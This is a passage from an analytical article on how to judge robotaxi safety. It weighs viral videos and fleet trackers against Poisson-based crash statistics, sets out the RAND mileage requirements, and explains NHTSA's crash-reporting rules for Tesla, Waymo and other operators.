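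Reddit users recognized a medical building in the frame, found the corner on Google Maps, and saw in Street View images that the posts had been there since at least February 2024. This rules out recent roadworks, and a survey car passing at any time in the previous two and a half years would have recorded the posts. An Electrek reader who also looked at the corner on a map thought the car must first have driven about a quarter of a mile along a shoulder painted with diagonal stripes, which would mean the mistake began well before the posts.

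The cause still has to be inferred. Electrek argues that the car detected the posts, since it stopped for them several times, but mistook a closed corner for a turning lane. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* says the car failed to identify a fixed obstacle. The repeated stops make Electrek's reading more likely. Electrek also warns that the car can't tell plastic from concrete, but the clip doesn't show that. The software may have judged that the posts would bend, or a remote employee may have told the car to go ahead. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff step in.

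#### Getting stuck in Houston, 2026

Tesla's Houston service began in April 2026 with only two cars in a small area, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). In July, Electrek reported that a robotaxi there had hit a tree stump while a Tesla remote operator was trying to steer it out of a dead-end street. A neighbor filming from the sidewalk would have seen only an empty car crashing, and could easily have posted the video as a software failure.

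The same caution applies when a car loops around the same streets and viewers blame faded lane markings. A video can show that the paint is worn and that the car went around again, but not that the worn paint caused the loop, because a closed road, a routing error or an instruction from remote staff could produce the same behavior. To test the explanation, someone would have to send several cars down the street before and after the city repainted the markings.

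A passenger filmed a Waymo circling a parking lot for several minutes, and the clip spread widely. TidBITS's *Waymo Robotaxis Offer a Glimpse of the Future of Driving*, an article in a newsletter about Apple products, notes that the passenger never mentions trying the app's prominent "Pull Over" button, and suggests he may have been playing to social media. That suspicion may be unfair, and the clip isn't enough to tell.

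#### The three-way standoff, October 2026

In late October, pedestrians in Austin filmed a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab blocking one another on a narrow street. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) embeds their video. The fullest description is in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays the filmer's account. Parked cars lined both sides of the street, and the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on. The Waymo kept edging forward. The Cybercab tried to reverse to make room, but after several moves back and forth the three cars were still stuck.

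The report doesn't say how long the standoff lasted, how it ended, or whether any of the three companies' remote staff were involved. It attributes the standoff to the companies' systems being unable to communicate and negotiate who goes first. That is plausible, but having a single operator doesn't seem to be enough to prevent standoffs, since three Waymos blocked a San Francisco street in much the same way the previous December.

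The evidence is thinner for another standoff in Austin in early November. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces photos by Chase Dowling, a Cybercab passenger, that show one Waymo nose to nose with the Cybercab and another close behind. Dowling said the Waymo in front had turned right at the light into the wrong lane. The photos fit that account but don't show the turn, so the only evidence that the Waymo made an illegal move is Dowling's account.

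### Riders' accounts of hills and narrow streets

Many first-hand accounts of difficult streets come from San Francisco, because Waymo has run there for years and the city is full of hills. A TidBITS article describes two Waymo rides there during a holiday visit as "essentially perfect". On crowded, hilly streets, the car backed up to let an SUV into a parking space, waited for a jaywalker, and avoided a bike messenger weaving between parked cars. Two rides are a small sample, and the writer was an enthusiastic tourist who had never seen the car drive badly.

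Two readers of the article described harder moments. One had commuted by Waymo every week for a couple of years and called it the "best driver ever". But one night the car stopped at the entrance to a narrow one-way street because a broken tree limb hung almost to the pavement. For about a minute the car repeatedly moved a foot forward and a foot back, then reversed out of the street. The reader assumed that the car was choosing between hitting something and breaking a traffic law, but that is a passenger's guess about the software.

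The other reader was driving their own car on a street with room for one lane beside the parked cars. They pulled into a gap to let an oncoming Waymo through, but it stopped and did not move. They eventually drove past it with inches to spare. The reader later thought they should have turned on their hazard lights to make their intentions clear. Nobody filmed either event, so both accounts rely on memory, but they include details that a short clip would probably have missed. The commuter's account is also more useful than a single complaint because it includes two years of ordinary trips.

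ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a December 6 TikTok video of the standoff, in which three Waymos block a dead-end residential street. Two of the cars seem to have hit each other, and a third, coming the other way, has stopped. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* calls the street steep and narrow and says outright that two of the cars had touched. Neighbors filmed only the aftermath, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. Waymo said that the cars were unoccupied. Nothing in the reports shows that the slope played a part, and a flat street of the same width might have produced the same jam.

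Brad Ideas' *I Get Back In A Waymo To Ride In San Francisco*, an older account from about the beginning of 2023, describes a smooth daytime trip through Cole Valley and Haight-Ashbury with nobody in the driver's seat. The writer, a former member of Google's car project, had driven to the pickup point with Tesla's supervised software, which mistook a two-way road for a one-way street and went down the wrong side. Both systems have changed a great deal since then, so the comparison is out of date.

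### What a clip can prove

A genuine video whose time and place have been confirmed proves that the behavior in it can happen. The bollard clip, for example, shows that a driverless Tesla can push through posts it has stopped for. One such video also refutes any claim that the car never behaves that way, however many uneventful rides there are.

Companies seldom say "never" in a way that a video could disprove. On July 22, less than four weeks before the bollard video appeared, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the company's unsupervised robotaxis had had "zero notable incidents". Tesla hasn't defined "notable", so it could decide that a few bent plastic posts don't count, and no video could show otherwise.

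Footage can also count in a car's favor by proving that it has driven a particular road, as the early videos of Tesla's test software did for small unmarked streets. But one successful trip down a steep lane doesn't show that the next car will manage it in the rain or with a delivery van in the way.

A clip can't show how often something happens, because you would also have to count the trips on which it didn't, and people rarely post those. Brad Ideas argues that one smooth trip, or even a hundred, only shows that a company is a contender, because the standard is tens of thousands of trips without incident. Supporting a claim about safety takes an even larger number of uneventful miles.

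The number of cars in a clip doesn't show how many separate failures occurred. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) relays a Tesla driver's video of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van had apparently stopped in the lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from going around it. It is better to count this as one failure than as 23, because all the cars met the same obstacle, presumably with much the same software, so once the first had stopped, the others were likely to stop too. The failure is still serious, since 23 human drivers would probably not all have waited.

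A video is useful evidence only if it is genuine and correctly identified, which can't be assumed. The newsletter Understanding AI at first included a video titled "Happy Tesla Robotaxi Launch Day" among its examples from Austin. It later published a correction because the video showed a Tesla running the company's supervised software, apparently in New York. For its June 2025 report, Reuters independently verified the locations of at least 11 of the videos that showed problems.

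### How footage gets selected

Public accounts of robotaxi rides depend first on who gets to ride. At the Austin launch, Tesla limited the service largely to invited investors, analysts and influencers. One was Dan Ives, a stock analyst who recommended Tesla shares and called the ride "very impressive". Most of the influencers had traveled from out of town. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that when Tesla began public rides without monitors in January 2026, Elon Musk promoted the change by sharing a video from a former Tesla engineer.

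Fans don't necessarily hide mistakes, though. Invited riders posted the videos of the wrong-way drive and the intersection drop-off, along with hours of smooth driving. Fans do tend to describe mistakes more forgivingly. After the car let two riders out at a traffic light, one said that it should have known not to stop there, and the other replied, "Opportunities for improvement". An error in a supporter's own video is stronger evidence than the same error in a critic's compilation, because the supporter had no reason to go looking for it.

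Critics have their own slant, and an earlier issue of The Road to Autonomy complained that both admirers and detractors of Tesla's Austin service had exaggerated. A later issue, *Truckin' Autonomously Up to Dallas*, announces a field report by people who rode in Tesla's driverless cars in Houston, and hints that the car "drives differently in Houston than it did in Austin". The remark is a useful warning against using one city's videos as evidence about another, but it rests on a few rides, and a change of software between visits could explain it.

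On press rides, the company often chooses the route. Brad Ideas describes several such rides in various cars, all of which went fine, on routes that the companies had surely tested beforehand. A Waymo engineer said that a competent team could make a good demonstration video in "a couple of quarters". A ride is a better test when the passenger picks the destination, but the service area still excludes some hard cases. In June 2025 Tesla's cars kept to a limited part of Austin and avoided difficult intersections. Many trips were also short, and two of the launch-day livestreams lasted three and five minutes.

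Viewers then decide which clips spread. By the time FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral* appeared, the TikTok video had more than 3 million views. A video of a Waymo driving up the same street and parking would be unlikely to draw that many. According to Understanding AI, a handful of minor glitches from Austin had received outsized attention. Its writer had helped spread one of them. Someone who learned about robotaxis only from widely shared clips would probably greatly overestimate how often they fail, while someone who watched only influencers' full rides might underestimate it.

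Videos of a ride may not show whether someone is driving the car remotely. On launch day a Tesla employee posted a photo that seemed to show a desk with a steering wheel, and a Tesla job advertisement described remote operators using a virtual-reality rig to do "complex and intricate tasks". Waymo says that its remote staff advise its cars but never drive them in real time. Understanding AI points out that a company called Halo already has people driving rental cars remotely at up to 25 mph, which is fast enough for parking lots and many left turns across traffic. Those were some of the most impressive parts of the Austin footage, so it matters most there who was driving. The Houston crash shows that Tesla's staff do sometimes steer its cars remotely. According to TheStreet, Senator Edward Markey asked the companies how often their cars need remote help and reported that every one refused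 to say. California's filings now give a figure for Waymo in that state.

Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* notes that an employee in a separate car might be following a robotaxi that has no monitor on board. A passenger filming through the windshield would not record that car, and a pedestrian might not realize it was connected to the robotaxi.

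Footage can also become outdated. When a company fixes a fault, it can update every car, but clips of the old behavior keep circulating. An update can spread a new mistake just as widely. An undated clip is therefore nearly worthless as evidence about today's cars. Even when a clip is dated, viewers usually can't tell which software version the car was running unless the company discloses it or the car's display shows it.

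### What fleet trackers count

Some enthusiasts have tried to track robotaxis more systematically than by collecting clips. The best-known effort is Robotaxi Tracker. It began when Ethan McKanna, then an engineering student at Texas A&M, worked out how Tesla's app communicates with its servers and used that to monitor the service. By December 2025 he had found 32 Model Ys in Austin (Electrek, 2025). In the summer of 2026 McKanna worked as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. The internship doesn't make the data wrong, but it is relevant to anyone using the site as an independent check on Tesla.

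According to the site's description of its methods, last updated in April 2026, users submit license plates with photos, and administrators review each submission before adding the car. Users can also log their own trips, with a screenshot as proof. An automated system repeatedly checks Tesla's quoted waiting time at fixed points in each service area. The site warns that its counts cover only the cars people have found, so the real fleet may be considerably larger.

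It estimates how many Tesla cars are active from the waiting times alone:

1. It turns each wait into a circle showing how far a car could have come in that time.
2. It works out the smallest set of circles that covers all the points, which gives an upper bound on the number of cars.
3. It finds the largest group of points of which no car could be serving two, which gives a lower bound.
4. It publishes the geometric mean of the bounds. With bounds of 4 and 9, for example, the estimate is the square root of 36, or 6 cars.

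When cars are busy, waits get longer and the circles get bigger, so the estimate falls even if the fleet hasn't shrunk. The availability figure has a similar problem. The site counts a point as unavailable when the app reports high demand or returns an error, so a service with too many customers can look like one that has broken down.

The site estimates Tesla's mileage from totals the company has published, such as 250,000 miles on October 22, 2025 and 650,000 on January 28, 2026. It spreads the miles between those dates according to how many cars seemed active. The curve can't reveal an error in Tesla's totals because it has to pass through them. Nearly all of those miles were driven with a monitor on board, since public rides without one began only six days before the January figure. The fleet chart counts Tesla cars that volunteers have found, but its Waymo numbers come from company statements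 and news reports, so the two lines don't measure the same thing.

Fleet trackers are also an uncertain guide to changes in fleet size. Early in 2026, Jalopnik reported that the tracker had found at most eight unsupervised Teslas in Texas, and that nobody had seen at least four of them for 30 days. Jalopnik took this as a sign that Tesla had cut the fleet. That may be right, but with so few people looking, a car could be in service for a month without being seen.

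In August the numbers jumped in the other direction. McKanna told reporters that all 170 Austin rides logged over two weeks had been unsupervised, in 54 different cars. A week earlier the site had shown only 28 active unsupervised cars across six markets. The Next Web attributes part of the increase to better data, because McKanna had revised lagging sources. The rest seems to be real, since riders on Reddit and X also reported that the monitors were gone. "Unsupervised" here means that an observer found no monitor in the car, so remote staff may still have been involved.

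A fleet tracker can show that a company has more cars on the street, that waits are getting shorter, or that its cars in a city no longer carry safety monitors. It doesn't measure safety, because it can't detect a near miss or a scrape against a wall. Robotaxi Tracker displays crash data, but it takes them from NHTSA's reports rather than from its own observers.

Trackers are most useful for comparing the number of filmed mistakes with the size of the fleet. Electrek counted only 14 Teslas operating without monitors across all markets in June 2026, and a handful of people regularly filmed them. Alvarez reports that by late October more than 1,000 vehicles were registered to Tesla's service in Texas, though not all of them were necessarily carrying passengers without a monitor. Even if the number of filmed mistakes rose fivefold over those months, the cars could still have been improving.

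## How much driving it takes to show that a car is safe

Crashes are rare, so a short driving record depends heavily on luck. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, a figure from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has such a crash about once in 20 years. An average driver has a 95% chance of getting through a year without one, so a crash-free year shows very little about anyone's driving.

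### Crashes as rare events

The usual model for events like these is the Poisson distribution. Suppose every mile carries the same small chance λ of a crash, whatever happened on the miles before it. Over n miles the expected number of crashes is λn, and the chance of having exactly k of them is

P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!

A car that averages one crash per 100,000 miles has a 37% chance of no crashes in any given 100,000 miles, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more.

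When there are no events, k is zero and the formula simplifies to e^(−λn). A record with no events can't prove that the rate is zero, but it makes high rates implausible. By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, or about 3. After n miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*. The true rate may be far below the bound.

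### Three clean records

A rider who has taken 100 uneventful trips of six miles each has covered 600 miles. That gives an upper bound on the crash rate of one per 200 miles, or 5,000 per million miles, which is more than 1,200 times the human rate. A car that crashed 100 times as often as people do would still have a 78% chance of completing those 600 miles without a crash. Hubbard puts the average Waymo trip in California at 4.25 miles, and 100 trips of that length give a bound of about 7,000 crashes per million miles.

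Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" in July 2026 covers much more driving, 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities. If the claim means there were no police-reportable crashes, the upper bound on the crash rate would be 7.9 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. A driver at the human rate would average 1.5 crashes over that distance and have none about 21% of the time. Tesla would need roughly 740,000 miles without a police-reportable crash to rule out, by the 5% standard, that its cars crash more often than human drivers.

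Because Tesla hasn't defined "notable", nobody outside the company knows whether the count was zero. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI software, said that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Such a crash belongs in the count if it was serious enough to report to the police, because human drivers also get hit while stationary. One would raise the bound from 7.9 to 12.5 per million miles, and two would raise it to 16.6. Elluswamy also said the record shows that cars can drive safely without lidar, radar or detailed maps. That may be true, but an average human driver would have had about a one-in-five chance of the same record.

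This argument about driverless cars began with deaths, which are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Based on the 2013 US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

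As human driving gets safer, a robotaxi fleet has to drive further to show that it is as safe. At a human death rate of 1.25 per 100 million miles, just below the 2023 rate, the fleet would need 240 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) shows the rate falling from 1.26 in 2023 to 1.19 in 2024 and an estimated 1.10 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the fleet would need about 273 million miles.

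For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, which would make the target 294 million miles. The full-year rate will probably be higher, as it was in 2025, when the rate was 1.05 in the first half and 1.15 in the second. The nonprofit National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the same six months, so the choice of source changes the target by about a tenth.

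Kalra and Paddock called it impossible to drive that far before putting the cars on sale. Waymo began carrying passengers without doing so first, and reached 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. At its spring pace, it would drive another 275 million miles, RAND's figure, in about 16 months. Average drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance. The rule of three applies only if nobody has died in any crash involving the fleet, whoever was at fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 430 million miles, and with two, to about 570 million.

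### When there are crashes to count

Once a fleet has driven far enough to have crashes, they can be used to estimate its crash rate, with some uncertainty. For counts above about 30, a rough 95% interval for the underlying average is the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. Waymo had 291 collisions in California in the second quarter of 2026, which gives an interval of 258 to 324, and 201 in the third quarter, which gives 173 to 229. Dividing by the miles driven gives 9.1 to 11.5 collisions per million miles in the second quarter and 5.2 to 6.9 in the third. These intervals are far apart, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the fall. They don't show the cause, which might be better software, the slow return to freeways or a larger share of empty cars.

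The interval narrows only with the square root of the count, so four times as many crashes are needed to halve its relative width. This is why the mileage climbs so steeply when the question gets harder than "no worse than a human". Kalra and Paddock worked out these distances from human rates for 2013:

| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
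|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if there are no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from a formula that also allows for the risk of missing a real improvement:

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

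Here λ₀ is the human rate, λ₁ is the robotaxi's true rate, 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly finding an improvement to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so showing a small improvement takes far more driving than showing a large one. If robotaxis had a death rate 5% lower than human drivers', showing it would take 215 billion miles.

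Larger improvements take fewer miles to prove. Against the human rate of 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, proving a 20% improvement takes about 30 million miles. For the 68% improvement that TechSpot reports for Waymo, the formula gives about one million miles, but it is rough when so few crashes are expected, and an exact Poisson calculation gives a little over two million. The study covered about 50 million miles. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, that implies about 64 crashes and an interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 per million. The comparison may have flaws, but the study had enough miles to show an improvement that large.

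Serious injuries are rarer than crashes but more common than deaths. Waymo says its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer. That means about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. With a count of 3, the 95% interval for the underlying average runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even the top of that range is less than a sixth of 58. The remaining doubt is about the 58, an estimate that depends on which human drivers Waymo compared itself with.

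That still leaves the risk of deaths uncertain. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that catastrophic crashes are rare and that the cars drive only on mapped city roads. A fleet could be excellent at avoiding crashes that break bones and still have an unusual kind of fatal crash once in several hundred million miles.

### Five alarming clips a week

The opposite mistake is to judge a large fleet by the number of bad rides that reach the internet. Suppose one ride in 100,000 goes badly enough to alarm people, and the fleet gives 500,000 rides a week, which is plausible given that Waymo gave about 357,000 a week in California alone in September 2026. The fleet would then average five alarming rides a week, and as many alarming clips if passengers filmed them all.

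If one ride in 100,000 goes badly, a passenger who takes two rides a week would wait about 960 years, on average, for a bad one. Someone who sees a new example of a bad ride nearly every day will find it hard to believe that the rate is so low.

The weekly number of clips also varies by chance. If the average is five, the Poisson formula gives eight or more clips in about one week out of seven, even when the cars haven't changed. A newspaper that reports a "surge" in such a week is probably reporting random variation. If the fleet grows fivefold, the average rises to 25 clips a week even though the risk per ride is the same.

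### When a single event matters

One event can matter. Its weight depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another, which is called the *likelihood ratio*. If Tesla's 380,000 miles really were free of police-reportable crashes, a car as good as Waymo's in the insurance institute's study would produce such a record 61% of the time, and a car that crashes at the human rate would do so 21% of the time. The ratio is 2.9, so the record should nearly triple the odds someone gives to "as good as Waymo" over "as good as a person". But someone who began at ten to one against would still be at more than three to one against.

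A bad event can be much stronger evidence. Suppose an observer rides 1,000 miles and sees the car drive through a closed barrier. If a careful human does this once in 10 million miles, and a car with a serious fault does it once in 100,000, the event is about 100 times as likely if the car has the fault. An observer who thought the chance of a fault was 1 in 200 should now put it at about 1 in 3. Hard braking is weaker evidence. If a faulty car does it only twice as often as a good driver, seeing it once only doubles the odds of a fault.

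However, the observer has to have been watching those 1,000 miles. A clip found online comes from the whole fleet, which may drive four million miles a week. At that mileage, the faulty cars would drive through 40 barriers a week. If people filmed every one, a week with a single clip would be strong evidence *against* the fault. But people film only some of these events, and nobody knows what share, so the ratio for an online clip could fall almost anywhere between these extremes.

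A single event also matters if it would happen again in the same conditions. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so a mistake at one closed lane may be repeated at all closed lanes of that type. The relevant measure is then failures per closed lane, and miles driven elsewhere don't count towards it. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after its cars had entered work zones, and that Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. The state's motor vehicle department called the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety". Hundreds of millions of safe miles did not show that the cars could handle freeway work zones, because few of those miles went past one.

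If a car fails at the first closed lane an observer picks to watch, the 5% standard rules out a failure rate below one in 20 for lanes like it. This calculation doesn't work for a clip that people share because the car failed, since nobody counted the cars that got through. Viewers of the Austin bollard clip, for example, don't know how many driverless Teslas had passed that corner correctly. Sending a few more cars past it would reveal more than another month of mileage.

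### What the arithmetic assumes

All of these calculations rest on assumptions that are not quite true: that each mile is independent of the others, that the software doesn't change, and that the mix of roads stays constant.

Miles driven by cars with the same software aren't independent, as the 23 Waymos stuck behind one van showed. If failures come in groups of four, 40 of them give about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be twice as wide as the formula gives. A clean record doesn't rule out future group failures, because a bad update can reach the entire fleet overnight.

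The software changes all the time. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers. Strictly, then, the count of miles driven starts again from zero with each release. At its spring pace of 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo could show within days that a new version running on every car still crashes much less than people do. Covering 273 million miles would take 70 weeks, and few versions are likely to stay in use that long, so any statistical claim about deaths must pool many versions and assume that none was much worse than the rest.

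Rapid growth helps a little with this. Tesla said its unsupervised mileage had been growing by a double-digit percentage every week for months. At 10% a week, half of all the miles would come from about the last seven weeks, so the record would mostly reflect recent software. Waymo's total includes much more old driving.

The mix of roads is the most serious problem for judging safety on unfamiliar ones. Suppose 2% of Tesla's 380,000 miles, or 7,600 miles, were on steep or unmarked streets. Even if the cars had no crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the crash rate for those streets would be about 400 per million miles. Averages across cities have the same problem. TechSpot notes that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but that it crashed slightly more often than they did in Austin, where it had driven few miles during the study period.

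Jang's method shares evidence between cities without treating them as identical. It estimates each city's crash rate by blending that city's own record with the other cities' data, and gives the local record more weight as it grows. Jang tested it on 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, with more than 90% of the miles in three of them. The local records received weights of 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from the other cities. The blend predicted crashes much better than each city's record alone. But if one city has a hazard that the others lack, the blend will pull that city's estimate toward the average and understate the danger until local crashes accumulate.

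### Near misses and simulation

Kalra and Paddock called for other methods to supplement road testing, including simulation and accelerated testing, which deliberately makes hard situations more frequent. Supporters of these methods argue that waiting for crashes is slow and grim when researchers can count earlier signs of danger.

Near misses are the most obvious of these signs. Engineers can define a near miss as any case where the *time to collision*, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing, falls below, say, one second. Suppose there are 50 near misses for every police-reportable crash. A car that crashes at the human rate would then have one or two crashes in 380,000 miles but about 77 near misses, enough to measure its near-miss rate to within about 22%.

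The weak point of this method is the assumed ratio of 50 near misses per crash. That ratio would have to come from human drivers or another fleet, and a robotaxi may not share it. A car that reacts in a fifth of a second can safely pass closer to things than a person can, so it may have many near misses per crash. A car that fails to detect certain objects may have almost none, because it hits them without braking. False alarms would also be counted as near misses. In the simulation by Nyberg and colleagues, for example, one planner braked hard at the top of an empty hill. The ratio can only be checked against real crashes, and the method was meant to avoid waiting for those.

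The rate of a common event can stay the same while crash risk changes. Hubbard found that collisions per mile among Waymo's cars in California fell by about 41% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while the cars stopped for remote assistance at the same rate per mile. These stops aren't near misses, but anyone who had used them as a stand-in for crashes would have reported no improvement.

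Simulation is faster than road testing because it skips the uneventful miles. If a particular dangerous cut-in happens once per 100,000 miles, a fleet must drive 100 million miles to meet it 1,000 times, while a computer can run 1,000 versions in an afternoon. If the simulated car avoids a crash in all of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of 3 in 1,000 encounters, or 3 crashes of this type per 100 million miles. If the cut-in actually happens three times as often as estimated, the per-mile bound is also three times higher.

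Simulation also covers only the situations that somebody thought to simulate, with other drivers who behave as the programmers expect. The policy that Wang and colleagues recently trained for Singapore still failed about once every 12 simulated minutes. At 25 mph, that is once every five miles, tens of thousands of times the human crash rate. This rate can help to compare training methods, but it would be useless for forecasting crashes on real streets. A reassuringly low rate from a simulator would need the same scrutiny.

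A company could earn more trust in its simulator by publishing predictions before it opens in a city, such as the number of police-reportable crashes in the first two million miles, and then reporting the actual count. If its cars crashed at the human rate, they would have about eight such crashes over that distance, enough to show that a prediction of one or two was badly wrong. Two million miles would be too few to check a prediction about deaths.

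## How crash reports are collected and what they leave out

Most public counts of robotaxi crashes in the United States start from one federal order, the Standing General Order (SGO), which NHTSA issued in 2021 and amended for the third time in April 2025. It requires the companies it names, currently 106, to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The companies include robotaxi operators, whether or not their cars carry a safety monitor, and makers of Level 2 systems, who have to report less. Much of the frustration researchers and journalists have with the reports arises because they use them to judge how safe the cars are, while NHTSA uses them to look for signs of defects.

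### From a scraped door to a public spreadsheet

Suppose that on Wednesday, October 28, 2026, a driverless robotaxi scrapes the door of a parked car while passing it on a narrow street. The repair will cost about $1,500. Nobody is hurt, and the robotaxi drives on.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a *crash* as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A scrape counts, and a robotaxi can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything. If it braked for no reason and the driver behind swerved into a fence, the robotaxi would be involved as long as someone alleged that its braking contributed.

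A company has to report a crash only if the automated system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. A crash is therefore still covered if the robotaxi handed control to a person two seconds before impact.

The deadline runs from when the company has *notice* of the crash, meaning information from any source and in any form, verified or not. A police report, a lawsuit or a news story is enough, and presumably so is a video from a passer-by. In this case the company has notice of the scrape the same evening, from the car's own sensors.

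The company has five calendar days to file if the crash does any of the following:

- kills someone
- sends anyone to a hospital for treatment
- involves hitting a pedestrian, a cyclist or anyone else outside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels
- sets off an airbag in any vehicle involved
- ends with a tow truck taking any of the vehicles away (for automated cars only, not Level 2)

The company must report a less serious crash by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report the crash if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or an object, but not if another vehicle hit the robotaxi.

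The scraped door goes in the monthly report, which is due on Monday, November 16, because the 15th is a Sunday. If a tow truck had taken the robotaxi away, the company would have had to report the crash by November 2, since the five-day limit includes the weekend.

If the company's engineers find on November 20 that a remote employee was steering at the time, the company must update its narrative, the free-text description of the crash, by December 15. It must report what it learns but doesn't have to look for more information, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

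NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets and updates them monthly. It shortens the date to the month and year, and removes personal information and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. In late November 2026, the latest crashes available to analysts were from September, so the October scrape would not yet have appeared.

Small differences in what happened decide whether a crash appears in the spreadsheet at all:

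| What happens | Report due |
|---|---|
| A driver bumps a robotaxi waiting at a light, causing $600 of damage | None |
| The same, but the other car's airbag goes off | Within five days |
| A robotaxi backs into a pole, causing $200 of damage | By the 15th of the next month |
| A robotaxi knocks over a cyclist, who goes home with a grazed knee | Within five days |
| A robotaxi stops a foot short of a pedestrian | None |
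| A robotaxi blocks a fire engine for five minutes | None |

The Tesla that pushed through plastic posts in Austin in August is a borderline case for reporting. If the car broke a post or scratched its paint, Tesla had to report the crash by mid-September, however little the repair cost, because no other vehicle was involved. If the posts sprang back and neither they nor the car was damaged, there was no crash to report.

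Before June 2025, companies had to report every crash involving an automated car, and the most serious ones within a day. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff on call over weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. The June 2025 amendment also ended most duplicate reports, in which an operator and a software developer each described the same crash. A drop in reported crashes after the amendment may therefore reflect the new rules rather than better driving.

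### What the files lack, and who has asked for it

NHTSA needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect crash reports, and in spring 2026 it asked for public comment on renewing that approval. It received 14 comments, four of them from the same person. Most supported the crash-reporting order and wanted it to cover more. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published on May 26, and left the order unchanged.

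#### Mileage

Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. The Virginia Department of Transportation (VDOT, 2026) pointed out that a system with ten reported crashes may be safer than one with two, depending on how far each drives. It asked for monthly mileage by state and, where feasible, by class of road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked for monthly mileage by location. The *AV Policy Framework* (2025) from ITS America, a transportation technology association, also proposes adding mileage to the order, as well as locations by zip code.

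Of these proposals, only Virginia's would separate quiet local streets from highways. Any study of crashes on unfamiliar kinds of road would need at least that distinction. Even Virginia's "local" total would not separate steep or unmarked streets from other local streets.

Collecting the mileage shouldn't be hard, because a robotaxi operator owns its fleet and, as Virginia noted, already tracks the distance each car covers. In a study of driver assistance in ordinary cars, MITRE (2025), a nonprofit research organization, found that monthly or yearly totals per vehicle are enough for some kinds of safety analysis.

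NHTSA answered that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards. It said that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the work for companies, and that investigators can ask for mileage when they need it. That is a reasonable answer for investigators, but everyone else has to rely on the mileage companies choose to publish, which can be unclear, as with Tesla's ten million "autonomous" miles.

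#### Near misses and blocked streets

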